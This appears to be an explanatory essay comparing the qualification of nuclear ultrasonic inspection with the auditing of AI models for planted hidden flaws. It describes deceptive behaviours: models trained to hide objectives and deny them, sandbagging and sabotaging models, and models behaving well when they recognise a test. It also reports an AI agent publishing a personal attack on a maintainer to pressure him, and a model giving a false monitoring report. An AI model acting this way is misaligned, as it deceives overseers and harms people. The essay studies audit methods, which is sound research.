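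Giving people the final say is also a limited safeguard, because they have it only over the areas they review. If two analysts each miss 10% of flaws, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. But if both review only the areas that the same network flagged, neither can find a flaw that the network missed. ENIQ rightly counts a network's greater consistency as an advantage over inspectors, but a consistent network will also make the same mistake at every plant that uses it.

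There is more public evidence on American tests. In a mock qualification for head penetrations, EPRI gave its network more than five times the usual amount of data. The network flagged every flawed region. It also flagged between 13% and 59% of the data, which EPRI attributes to the large number of flaws in the specimens.

Elen and colleagues tested Trueflaw's commercial system on a different task, inspecting welds that join dissimilar metals. The April 2025 version found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies it found 37 of 40. Only 44% of its counted indications were real flaws, so it made about 47 false calls. This would be a poor result for a system working alone. False calls matter less for a screening tool, because an analyst can dismiss them, but the three misses matter just as much.

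Regulators have been cautious. The NRC has continued to pay for independent tests, and PNNL's *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* described the evaluation of a screening tool as still under way in June 2026. Elen's research poster, *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, lists retraining the models among the next steps, to find out whether they need data from each site. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has looked at the wider question of whether existing rules suit machine learning. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) set out to advise on this, and a broader study of AI safety, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, followed in March 2026.

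Outside the nuclear industry, Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and offshore equipment, has issued a guidance note on machine learning in inspection. It covers development, validation, deployment and governance, and leaves responsibility for the result with qualified people and organisations. The note is advisory and doesn't replace any required qualification. idw's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the German materials institute BAM and its partners have developed an AI assistant to help inspectors evaluate ultrasonic data.

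### What has to replace physical reasoning

For the network, the best replacement is a blind test on real flaws in welds that were not used in its training. The qualification body should count the distinct flaws and welds in that test rather than the images, because thousands of altered images may contain very little independent evidence. Such a test again requires test pieces that are scarce. Virtual flaws can ease the shortage by showing how a network responds to the same crack in many backgrounds, but they can't supply kinds of crack that nobody has recorded.

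Virtual flaws could also help to measure a network's detection cut-off when none is specified. An engineer could weaken a recorded echo in small steps, at many places along the weld, and note the level at which the network stops flagging it. The justification could then compare that level with the weakest echo expected from a specified crack. This would restore part of the argument from margins, provided the network responds consistently to echo strength and the recorded echoes have realistic shapes.

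Software can help only if the beam reaches the crack and enough sound returns to the probe. Virkkunen and colleagues found that the same crack was difficult for both the inspectors and the network, and attributed the differences in difficulty mainly to relative echo strength. A justification for a system with a network therefore needs the usual analysis of beam angles, tilt, grain noise and coverage, followed by separate experimental evidence that the network will flag the signals the analysis predicts.

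This still leaves flaws that nobody specified, such as the hydrogen flakes at Doel. If a network trained only on cracks had screened those recordings first, it might have flagged the flakes because of their strong echoes, or classified them as harmless, in which case nobody would have looked at them.

Operators could have people review a random sample of the unflagged data, or add a second network that flags anything unusual. Elen and colleagues tested an anomaly detector of this kind. It flagged 268 of 269 flawed images but also 183 of 327 clean ones, so an analyst would still have had to review more than half of the clean images.

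## How AI audit methods are tested today on models with planted flaws

A network that screens ultrasonic recordings reports either a flaw or no flaw. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude, writes text on almost any subject and can operate other software, so it can go wrong in many more ways. It might flatter its users, quietly favour one country's interests, or do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills. An AI audit is a search for hidden behaviours, objectives or capabilities like these.

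To test an audit method, researchers train a model to have an undesirable trait and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. They usually call such a model a "model organism".

### What auditors can do with a model

The simplest method is to talk to the model, either asking about its goals or putting it in situations where a hidden behaviour might appear. A chatbot's training mostly shapes what it writes as the assistant, so information withheld in that role may appear in other text it produces. Auditors can therefore ask it to write the user's next message, give it plain text to continue, or prefill its reply by writing the first words for it.

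If the developer shares the training data, auditors can search it. Semantic search finds passages related in meaning to the query even when the wording differs, so it may find the material that caused the model's flaw.

Auditors with access to the weights can also study the activations, the numbers that the network computes between its input and output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits these numbers into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into likely next words, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. Auditors can also use steering, which means altering the activations, for instance to push the model towards honesty, and observing how its replies change. Researchers call these methods white-box tools, as opposed to black-box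 tools, which only exchange text with the model.

An auditing agent is a language model that uses some of these tools to investigate another model. It saves labour, and it can repeat the same audit many times without carrying over the answer from earlier runs.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, announced the results of a blind auditing game, which Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The planted flaw concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught a version of Claude that these programs had 52 biases, all fictional, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They trained it to seek high scores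 instead of doing what people wanted, and then to hide this when questioned.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the weights and a sample of the training data all found it. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, as a customer would, and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

One successful technique used sparse autoencoders, which revealed features that became active when the model was pursuing its objective, even in response to innocent questions. Another had the model write the user's messages. Samuel Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user sometimes fully revealed the objective.

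Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, report that this technique revealed something about the biases in only 1.2% of samples from the original model. Asking the model to continue a third-person description of the assistant worked in 11.4%. Even at 1.2%, an auditor who takes 100 samples has about a 70% chance of getting at least one revealing reply.

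The game showed that skilled people with enough access could find a well-hidden objective. But all three successful teams found the same flaw, so their results resemble three inspections of one crack. The comparison between kinds of access is also weak, because only one team lacked the weights and data, and that team may have failed for another reason.

### Replacing the teams with agents

People who have learned which flaw was planted in a model can't be tested on that model again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, adds that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics. The paper describes three auditing agents that avoid both problems.

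The first agent investigated the model from the March game. Under realistic conditions, it found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck with an early hypothesis. When researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools (the white-box tools that study activations) and semantic search of the training data were key to success.

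The second agent had an easier task because researchers told it which behaviour to look for. It designed a test, which distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The third agent held hundreds of conversations to look for any concerning behaviour, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. If the ten were a fair sample of independent flaws, this result would show with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least about 39%. The agent also produced many suspicious-looking transcripts that a person had to review.

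Anthropic acknowledged that it developed the first agent on the same game it used to test the agent. It took measures against overfitting, but the 13% and 42% figures may still overstate how well the agent would do on a new flaw.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection, made up of versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, another invents citations when users ask for sources on AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

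The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on transcripts of example conversations that show it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by giving them discreet replies to imitate or by using a stricter method that also penalised confessions. This makes four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in all. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before the models were trained not to confess, those trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on transcripts. The stricter method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

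The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. After each investigation it named up to ten possible behaviours, and the audit counted as a success if at least one was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools, so each percentage below comes from 896 runs.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
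| Chat and batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of prefilled replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the replies. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. The agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

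Detection rates varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. Some tools helped a lot in one case and not at all in another. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation. On models that cheat in programming tests, the autoencoder also found relevant features, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

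Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. They had another model judge whether each tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour, so unlike the investigators at North Anna, they could tell missing evidence from overlooked evidence.

AuditBench is much less informative about false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a clean model. A run can also count as a success despite nine wrong guesses. Someone who knew the 14 behaviours could name ten of them at random and succeed 71% of the time, more often than the agent did with its best tool. The success rate is therefore meaningful only if the agent has to think of the behaviours itself.

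### Tests that included innocent models

Two blind games included benign models, and their results were very different. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and their partners, describes a search for sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The other three had harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, that might mislead an auditor. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

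The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labelling all three benign ones as sandbagging. In a second phase, they could also train the models. They then caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The technique looks promising for removing sandbagging, though Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging that arose naturally might be harder to remove.

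Anthropic's auditors did much better in the second game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign versions. An agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. An Anthropic researcher who also reviews the company's real audits then had two hours to reach his verdicts. He classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would do one time in 32.

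The samples are still very small. At 95% confidence, catching three saboteurs out of three shows only that the detection rate is at least 37%, and clearing two benign models out of two shows only that the false-alarm rate is at most about 78%. The agent's own report identified just one of the three saboteurs. Transcripts of the other two contained clear evidence, but the agent lost it when averaging and summarising thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

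The results of the two games are compatible. The people who made the sandbagging models were trying to defeat the auditors, while the saboteurs were not trained to evade an audit. A real hidden flaw could resemble either kind.

The second game also showed how difficult it is to be sure that a model is benign. One of the two benign models gave a clearly false and misleading report when the agent asked it to monitor another system, although nobody had trained it to mislead. An auditor who flags behaviour like this may be making a false call, or may have found a real flaw that nobody planted.

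### Counting the specimens

An inspector would count distinct flaws and separate pieces of steel. The equivalents for AI are distinct planted behaviours and distinct base models (the models researchers started from). The last row of the table comes from *The Model Organism Lottery*, in which Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines, to test white-box tools.

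| Collection | Models with a planted flaw | Distinct flaws | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 auditing game | 1 | 1 | A version of Claude |
| The later copy of that model | 1 | The same one | Llama 3.3 70B |
| AuditBench, main set | 56 | 14 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Sandbagging games, including a practice round | 4 | 1 | Llama 3.3 70B in the final game |
| Sabotage game | 3 | 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
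| Szablewski and colleagues | 157 | 3 | OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it |

The 222 models are built from five base models and contain about 20 distinct flaws. Even a method that found all 20 would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that its detection rate is at least about 86%. This assumes that the flaws are independent and alike, and they are clearly not alike. If secret loyalty is a flaw type of its own, AuditBench has one example of it, the preference for Russia, in four versions. An auditor would want to see other countries and other triggers before claiming that a method detects secret loyalties in general.

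The 896 runs behind each AuditBench percentage have the same limitation as virtual flaws in ultrasonic data. The runs measure very precisely how the agent performs on these 14 behaviours, but add no information about how it would perform on any other behaviour.

None of the flaws in the table occurred naturally. To measure how often auditors miss naturally occurring flaws, researchers would need models with such flaws that someone had confirmed by other means before the audit.

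### Why copies are cheap and natural cases are few

Building the first of a new kind of planted-flaw model can take a lot of work. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told VentureBeat that the one for the 2025 game was "a multi-month, somewhat difficult project". Variations then take much less work. For AuditBench, other language models wrote the 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents used to train each planted behaviour, and the researchers trained only a small set of weights added to the original model. Copying the finished model costs almost nothing, and it needs no warehouse space, unlike a steel test piece.

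Natural flaws are much harder to confirm than planted ones. Metallurgists can cut a weld open and measure every crack, but nobody can yet examine a model's weights and list its flaws. Researchers usually learn of a natural flaw because the model has misbehaved, and by then auditors know what to look for.

Anthropic (2026) describes a real, unplanned failure. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A single incident doesn't establish how often the underlying model behaves this way or what in its training was responsible. Researchers need that information to score an audit as right or wrong.

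Researchers trust planted flaws mainly because they know in advance what an auditor should find. Anthropic argues that this lets them measure how much an auditor finds, and that repeated runs can show whether a tool helps. Another reason, given in the replication of the 2025 model, is that the planted objective resembles a known problem. Commercial models exploit biases in the programs that score them, which contributes to their tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

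Anthropic says that artificial behaviours may not be representative of those in real models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems emerged more diffusely. They add that nobody knows which training method produces models closest to future ones in how hard they are to audit.

### Whether success carries over

The results so far suggest that success often doesn't carry over even from one way of planting a flaw to another. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the simpler training against confession, but 22.2% for models trained on transcripts with the stricter version, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the second group, nine of the 12 additional tools made the agent do worse than it did with chat alone, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage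 points.

Results may also depend on the base model. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues copied the 2025 objective into Llama, the two techniques that had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples revealed almost nothing. But the team also simplified the training, which may explain the difference instead. A sparse autoencoder did find a feature that became active when the copy exploited a bias, but nobody ran a blind game on the copy, so it is unclear whether auditors would have understood the feature.

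Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly. They planted each quirk using seven training methods and adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often. The results of four white-box techniques still varied widely with the training method, and a method that made one quirk easy to detect did not reliably do so for another. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers had worked them into the original training data instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder still to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model with a planted flaw.

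This is worrying because a natural flaw would also arise during ordinary training. If natural flaws resemble the harder cases, tests on the usual planted flaws overstate how well white-box tools work. But the models in this study were tiny by commercial standards, with about a billion weights each, and larger ones may behave differently.

One explanation is that narrow finetuning, the usual way to plant a flaw, leaves traces in the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of 33 planted-flaw models with those of the models they came from. The differences reliably revealed the subject of the extra training. Machined notches in ultrasonic trials raise a similar doubt about whether planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones.

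Training can also distort the test in the other direction. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that planting a flaw often damages a model's general abilities. The researchers took 80 small models that others had trained to follow a hidden decision rule and retrained them by a gentler method. After retraining, the logit lens recovered the rule better in the models whose general abilities had improved most. Among 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, the correlation between general knowledge and how well the logit lens revealed the rule was 0.76.

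A planted flaw can be easier to find than a natural one because the training that plants it leaves marks, or harder because that training has damaged the model. Researchers don't know which effect is larger in a given model, so they can't correct for this with a fixed allowance.

They also disagree about the remedy. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the training data to make the traces fainter. Wang and colleagues advise against adding ordinary conversations indiscriminately, because some models trained this way wrote worse replies and reasoned less naturally. They suggest averaging the planted-flaw model's weights with the original's instead. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it can also weaken the flaw, so researchers have to check that the model still shows it.

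### Audits of released models

Developers already use these methods on models they are about to release, and publish findings in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. For the system cards of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used auditing agents to look for traits such as scheming and self-preservation. The agent that had found seven of ten planted behaviours also found unplanned ones in Claude 4, including one Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

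These discoveries are the best evidence that the tools can find flaws nobody planted. But the audits don't provide a detection rate, because the system card could not include any other behaviour that the agent overlooked in the same model. The audits also rely on a model behaving as it would in use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) questions this, because some models' outputs include the suspicion that they are being tested.

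Audits that find nothing also count as evidence. According to Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic cited its audits of several Claude models when it argued in a report that the models were unlikely to sabotage the company. Marks told VentureBeat in 2025 that if expert auditors look for a hidden goal and fail to find one, "that will provide some assurance". The amount of assurance depends on how often the same auditors would miss a goal that was there, and nobody has measured that miss rate for flaws that arise naturally.

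A second, independent audit of the same model could help estimate how many flaws were missed. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own tests on each other's public models. Suppose one audit finds ten real flaws in a model and another finds eight, with four in common. The second audit has found 40% of the first one's flaws. If it detects 40% of all flaws, its eight discoveries imply about 20 in total, six of which neither audit found. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate would be too low if both teams used similar tools and so overlooked the same flaws, which is likely while so much of the field relies on one company's methods.

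## Could an AI audit method be qualified by technical justification?

Nobody appears to have proposed qualifying an AI audit method the way European nuclear operators qualify an inspection. The closest existing idea is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. But a safety case is about the AI model, whereas a technical justification would be about the audit method. If a developer's safety case relies on an audit that found no hidden loyalties, its readers need to know how likely the audit was to miss one.

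The draft justification below follows ENIQ's steps. The AI example and its numbers are only illustrative, like the pipe calculations earlier.

### A probe for one hidden behaviour

The audit method in the example is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and scores them for one behaviour. To build a probe, researchers record the activations while a model shows the behaviour and while it doesn't, then fit a set of weights that separates the two. In the simplest kind, the score is

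score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations in one layer of the network, and w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights. The auditor sets a cut-off, and an answer that scores above it counts as a detection. The auditor can also see how far each answer's score falls above or below the cut-off, which is an advantage over the ultrasonic networks described earlier.

Developers already use similar tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that OpenAI runs on its models' activations during training and testing. They check every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. This shows the approach is practical at scale, but the article gives no detection or false-call rates.

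The hidden behaviour in this example is a national bias, like the preference for Russia in AuditBench, a collection of models with planted flaws. The audit might cover chat models built on Llama 3.3 70B. The claim might then be that it will flag at least 95% of those that covertly slant 5% or more of their English answers on international affairs towards one of 20 named countries, and at most 5% of those that are unbiased.

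The developer would supply the input information, as a plant operator does. It would need to define "slant" in a way others could check. For example, auditors could ask each question twice with the two countries swapped, and judges could look for differences that the facts don't explain. "Covertly" could mean that the model denies the preference when asked. The developer would also have to list the situations where the bias might appear, such as conversations with users who say they work for a government.

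The 5% figure is harder to justify. Specialists in fracture mechanics can estimate how large a crack in the pipe has to be before it becomes dangerous. There is no comparable calculation for slanted answers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a safety limit, a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. But nobody knows how to work back from a limit like that to an acceptable percentage of slanted answers, so the 5% would have to be a judgement.

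### The essential parameters

The next table lists parameters that could significantly affect the result.

| Essential parameter | Value in the example | Existing evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | Llama 3.3 | 56 AuditBench models | Results for the same bias in other families |
| Model size | 70 billion weights | AuditBench at this size, and Szablewski and colleagues' models at about a billion | The same bias planted at several sizes |
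| How the model acquired the bias | Any training method | Large differences between training methods in both collections | Confirmed cases from ordinary training |
| Access | Full access to the activations | Developers already have it | A check that the audited model is the one in use |
| Prompts | 1,000 fixed questions | AuditBench results with several ways of prompting | Evidence that these questions would bring out the bias |
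| Layer and cut-off | Fixed before the trials | Auditors can measure the scores of clean models | How far either could change without harm |

Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations per layer and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, so a probe made for one won't fit the other. Even two models with the same number of activations may use them differently. The qualification would therefore have to cover a procedure for making probes rather than a single probe, and the auditors would need new planted-flaw models for every new base model.

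The training method is the most troublesome parameter because it strongly affected the white-box tools in Szablewski and colleagues' tests. An auditor usually doesn't know how a hidden bias arose, so the claim has to cover every plausible origin. This is like inspecting a reactor weld without knowing whether its cracks came from fatigue or stress corrosion.

Developers also retrain their models often. If the qualification body had to requalify the probe after every update, the certificate might never be current. Buhl and colleagues suggest building an allowance for change into a safety case, such as a certain amount of further training, and preparing a new case once the developer exceeds it. ENIQ similarly recommends qualifying a range of beam angles. But it expects the writer to justify the range, and nobody has established how much further training a probe for national bias can tolerate.

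### The calculation nobody can do

A layer's activations form a vector with 8,192 dimensions. The probe measures how far this vector extends in one direction, which its builders chose because the biased models in their training set shifted that way. If another model's bias shifts the activations at an angle θ to this direction, the probe measures only cos θ of the shift, or half of it at 60 degrees.

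The effect on the audit depends on the margin. Suppose the scores of unbiased answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 2.33, which 1% of them exceed. In the planted-flaw models used to build the probe, bias raises the score by 4. The audit flags a model if more than 20 of its 1,000 answers exceed the cut-off. An unbiased model would average ten such answers and would be flagged less than one time in 500. The results below are for a model that slants 50 of its 1,000 answers.

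| Angle between the new bias and the probe's direction | Signal received | Slanted answers above the cut-off | Chance that the audit flags the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 45° | 71% | 69% | Over 99.9% |
| 60° | 50% | 37% | About 95% |
| 75° | 26% | 10% | About 6% |
| 90° | None | 1% | Under 0.2% |

Because the audit combines many answers, its claimed detection rate of 95% would hold at fairly large angles, up to about 60 degrees. Beyond that, detection falls quickly.

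This resembles the argument for tilted cracks, but the engineer with the pipe can calculate the effect of an 8-degree tilt without making a crack, because sound reflects according to known laws. No validated theory predicts the angle for a bias nobody has seen, so the auditor has to measure it, which requires a model with that bias. In 8,192 dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always within about two degrees of a right angle. If a new bias is unrelated to the ones used to build the probe, the audit will therefore almost certainly miss it. A bias might also have no single direction, in which case the whole calculation would be wrong.

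Auditors could partly make up for this with measurements. They could plant preferences for ten of the 20 countries and compare the directions. If all ten lay within 45 degrees of the probe's direction, auditors could reasonably expect much the same of the other ten, at least if those were planted in the same way. This regularity would be useful but much weaker than a law, because it would give no reason to expect the angles to stay the same under a different training method.

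Other kinds of AI evaluation have the same weakness. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute complained that many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people using it, lack hypotheses and control conditions and "have weak or unclear theoretical motivation" (quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results generalise much beyond the settings tested. ENIQ expects a technical justification to supply this kind of generalisation.

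### The hardest bias and the trials still needed

The writer of the justification next has to identify the worst case. It could be a bias that the model learned by imitating another biased model, since white-box tools generally did worst on quirks acquired that way. It could also be a bias worked into the original training data, or one that appears only in rare circumstances.

Choosing between these is difficult. With the pipe, geometry shows how wall thickness and tilt combine. Here the evidence comes from separate experiments, and their results differed from quirk to quirk. The writer could plant the bias in all these ways and see which is hardest to detect, but would have little basis for ruling out a harder combination that hadn't been tried.

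A separate problem is that the questions may miss rare circumstances. If a model slants its answers only for government officials, and none of the 1,000 questions mentions an official, the probe may have nothing to detect. An engineer can draw the regions of a weld that the beam doesn't reach and calculate their share of the volume, but nobody can map all the circumstances in which a model might change its behaviour. The certificate should therefore list the circumstances that the questions cover and apply only to those.

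The trials would take fewer resources than they would for a reactor. Combining twenty countries with three kinds of circumstance gives 60 biases, which is enough for 59 trials. Detecting all 59 would support a detection rate of 95% if the cases were independent and representative, and no false alarms on another 59 clean models would support the 5% limit. Researchers have already built collections of this size. Several teams that haven't read the justification should plant the biases, to avoid the double counting that Gandossi and Simola's formula can't correct.

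All 60 would still be planted. Covert biases that arose by themselves are the equivalent of real cracks, and no confirmed set of them exists. However, some natural flaws, such as a habit of flattering users, are easy to confirm because they are not hidden. Researchers could build a probe for flattery and compare its scores on natural open cases, planted open cases and planted hidden cases. If the scores were similar, they would have some reason to expect a similar result for natural hidden cases. ENIQ's comparisons of notches with real cracks on small blocks have the same purpose. Researchers would still be assuming that what they found for flattery also holds for national bias.

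If the trials went well, a cautious qualification body could issue a limited certificate covering biases that someone has deliberately trained into a Llama 3.3 70B model by one of the methods tested, but not biases that arose in ordinary training. This would still be useful for detecting sabotage. An employee or intruder who secretly retrained a model to favour a country would be doing much the same as researchers who plant flaws in test models, so a planted flaw is a fairly realistic specimen of this kind of sabotage.

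### The dispute over structured arguments

The reasons for writing a technical justification overlap with those for writing an AI safety case. Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, say that a safety case needs a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and that reviewers should treat the system as unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise. Writing the argument out helps developers and outsiders spot gaps. It also lets developers choose methods that suit a particular system, which matters when the technology changes faster than the rules. European nuclear regulators and operators had similar reasons for moving away from prescribed techniques after PISC.

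Buhl and colleagues take four types of argument from Clymer and colleagues (2024). A developer can argue that the model:

- is not capable of causing serious harm
- could cause harm, but control measures prevent it
- could cause harm, but reliably doesn't
- is safe according to other AI systems that have checked it

The first type is the easiest to support today, but it stops working once models become capable enough to be dangerous. The other three lack well-established methods. The third depends on detecting hidden objectives, so a developer using it would need evidence that its audits can detect them. A technical justification for each audit method could supply part of that evidence.

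Developers have begun to accept the principle. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

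Critics say safety cases can create false assurance, because a good case is very difficult to write and to review effectively. A writer who wants approval can select favourable evidence and present it persuasively. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners consider them effective. Such evidence would be hard to get, since serious accidents are rare with or without a safety case.

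The usual reply, that an independent reviewer can challenge the argument, is convincing only if the reviewer has enough expertise and can demand more trials. At North Anna, the justification asserted that new probe angles would compensate for the tapered weld but included no calculation, and a more demanding reviewer could have rejected it. The reviewer's independence also matters. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's guidelines call for several senior managers to review each safety case, and each of them can veto the training run. These managers include the heads of the research being reviewed, so the arrangement falls short of the independence that ENIQ expects of an in-house qualification body.

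*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) re-examines AI safety cases in light of older safety-critical industries, where a safety case includes an assessment of how much confidence its argument deserves and is updated throughout the system's life. Both practices would help in qualifying a probe. The qualification body could require the writer of the technical justification to state their confidence in each step, and to revise it whenever the probe misses something that another audit finds.

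Another objection is that nobody can list all the ways an AI model might go wrong. Buhl and colleagues say that it is virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a general-purpose system, and suggest that some safety cases may need a narrower scope. A narrow claim makes it possible to qualify the probe, but 20 qualified probes for 20 behaviours would provide no assurance about a 21st. A probe for national bias is also less likely than the ultrasound at Doel to reveal an unexpected flaw by luck, because its builders fitted it to one behaviour. Developers would still need to search broadly with methods that can't be qualified for any particular flaw.

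The hardest objection to answer seems to be that interpretability has no laws like those of wave physics. ENIQ's practice partly answers it. A complete theory isn't necessary, since ENIQ lets trials make up for weak predictions, both for austenitic welds and for systems that use neural networks.

However, those inspections still rest on physics. At Ringhals, engineers can work out whether sound reaches a crack and returns to the probe, and the network only has to recognise the resulting signal. An AI model has no well-understood step before the classifier, so auditors have to determine by experiment both how the flaw affects the activations and how the probe responds to that effect. Qualification may still be possible, but each trial can support only claims about models and flaws very similar to the ones in it.

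### When the model may recognise the test

An AI model might change its behaviour because it is being tested. If it has learned that testers penalise a certain behaviour, it could behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. A crack can also change between operation and inspection, for example by closing when the stress on it changes, but it never changes because someone is inspecting it. Miles Brundage, who founded an institute for AI auditing after leaving OpenAI, discussed this difficulty with AI models as the "Volkswagen problem" in an interview published by the website Lawfare (Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026)). Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

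Measurements in 2025 and 2026 showed that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and some state in their reasoning that they suspect one. The rates vary considerably with the model, the realism of the test and the way researchers ask. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour, but developers still take the problem seriously. OpenAI's guidelines, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress.

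In the example, a biased model that recognises 80% of the audit's questions as tests and answers those fairly would slant only ten of its 1,000 answers instead of 50. The chance of flagging it would then fall from over 99.9% to about 35%, even if the probe's direction matched the bias exactly. If the model recognised all the questions, the audit would be no more likely to flag it than to flag a clean one. A fixed list of 1,000 questions is therefore risky, because copies of it might appear in a model's training data.

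A blind trial with ordinary planted-flaw models won't reveal this weakness. The model makers would need to include specimens that show the bias in realistic use but not in anything that looks like a test. Such specimens would be a strong candidate for the worst case and are feasible to make, although a model trained to respond to particular signs of a test may react to different signs from one that learned to do so by itself.

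Some tools depend much less on the model's cooperation than others.

| Audit tool | What the auditor needs from the model | Effect if the model recognises a test |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about its goals | A truthful answer | It can lie |
| Staged situations | Its normal behaviour | It can behave well |
| Continued text or simulated user messages | Revealing text outside the assistant's role | It may still withhold information |
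| A probe during a test | Activations associated with the behaviour | Fewer or none may occur |
| A probe during real use | The same activations | No test for the model to recognise |
| Search of the training data | Nothing | None |

Searching the training data depends least on the model's cooperation, because the auditor doesn't have to run the model. But a search finds only flaws with a recognisable cause in the data, and it can't show that the model learned them. A probe has an advantage over conversation, because a model can write a false answer without controlling every activation. That advantage is smaller if the model doesn't engage in the behaviour being tested for during the test.

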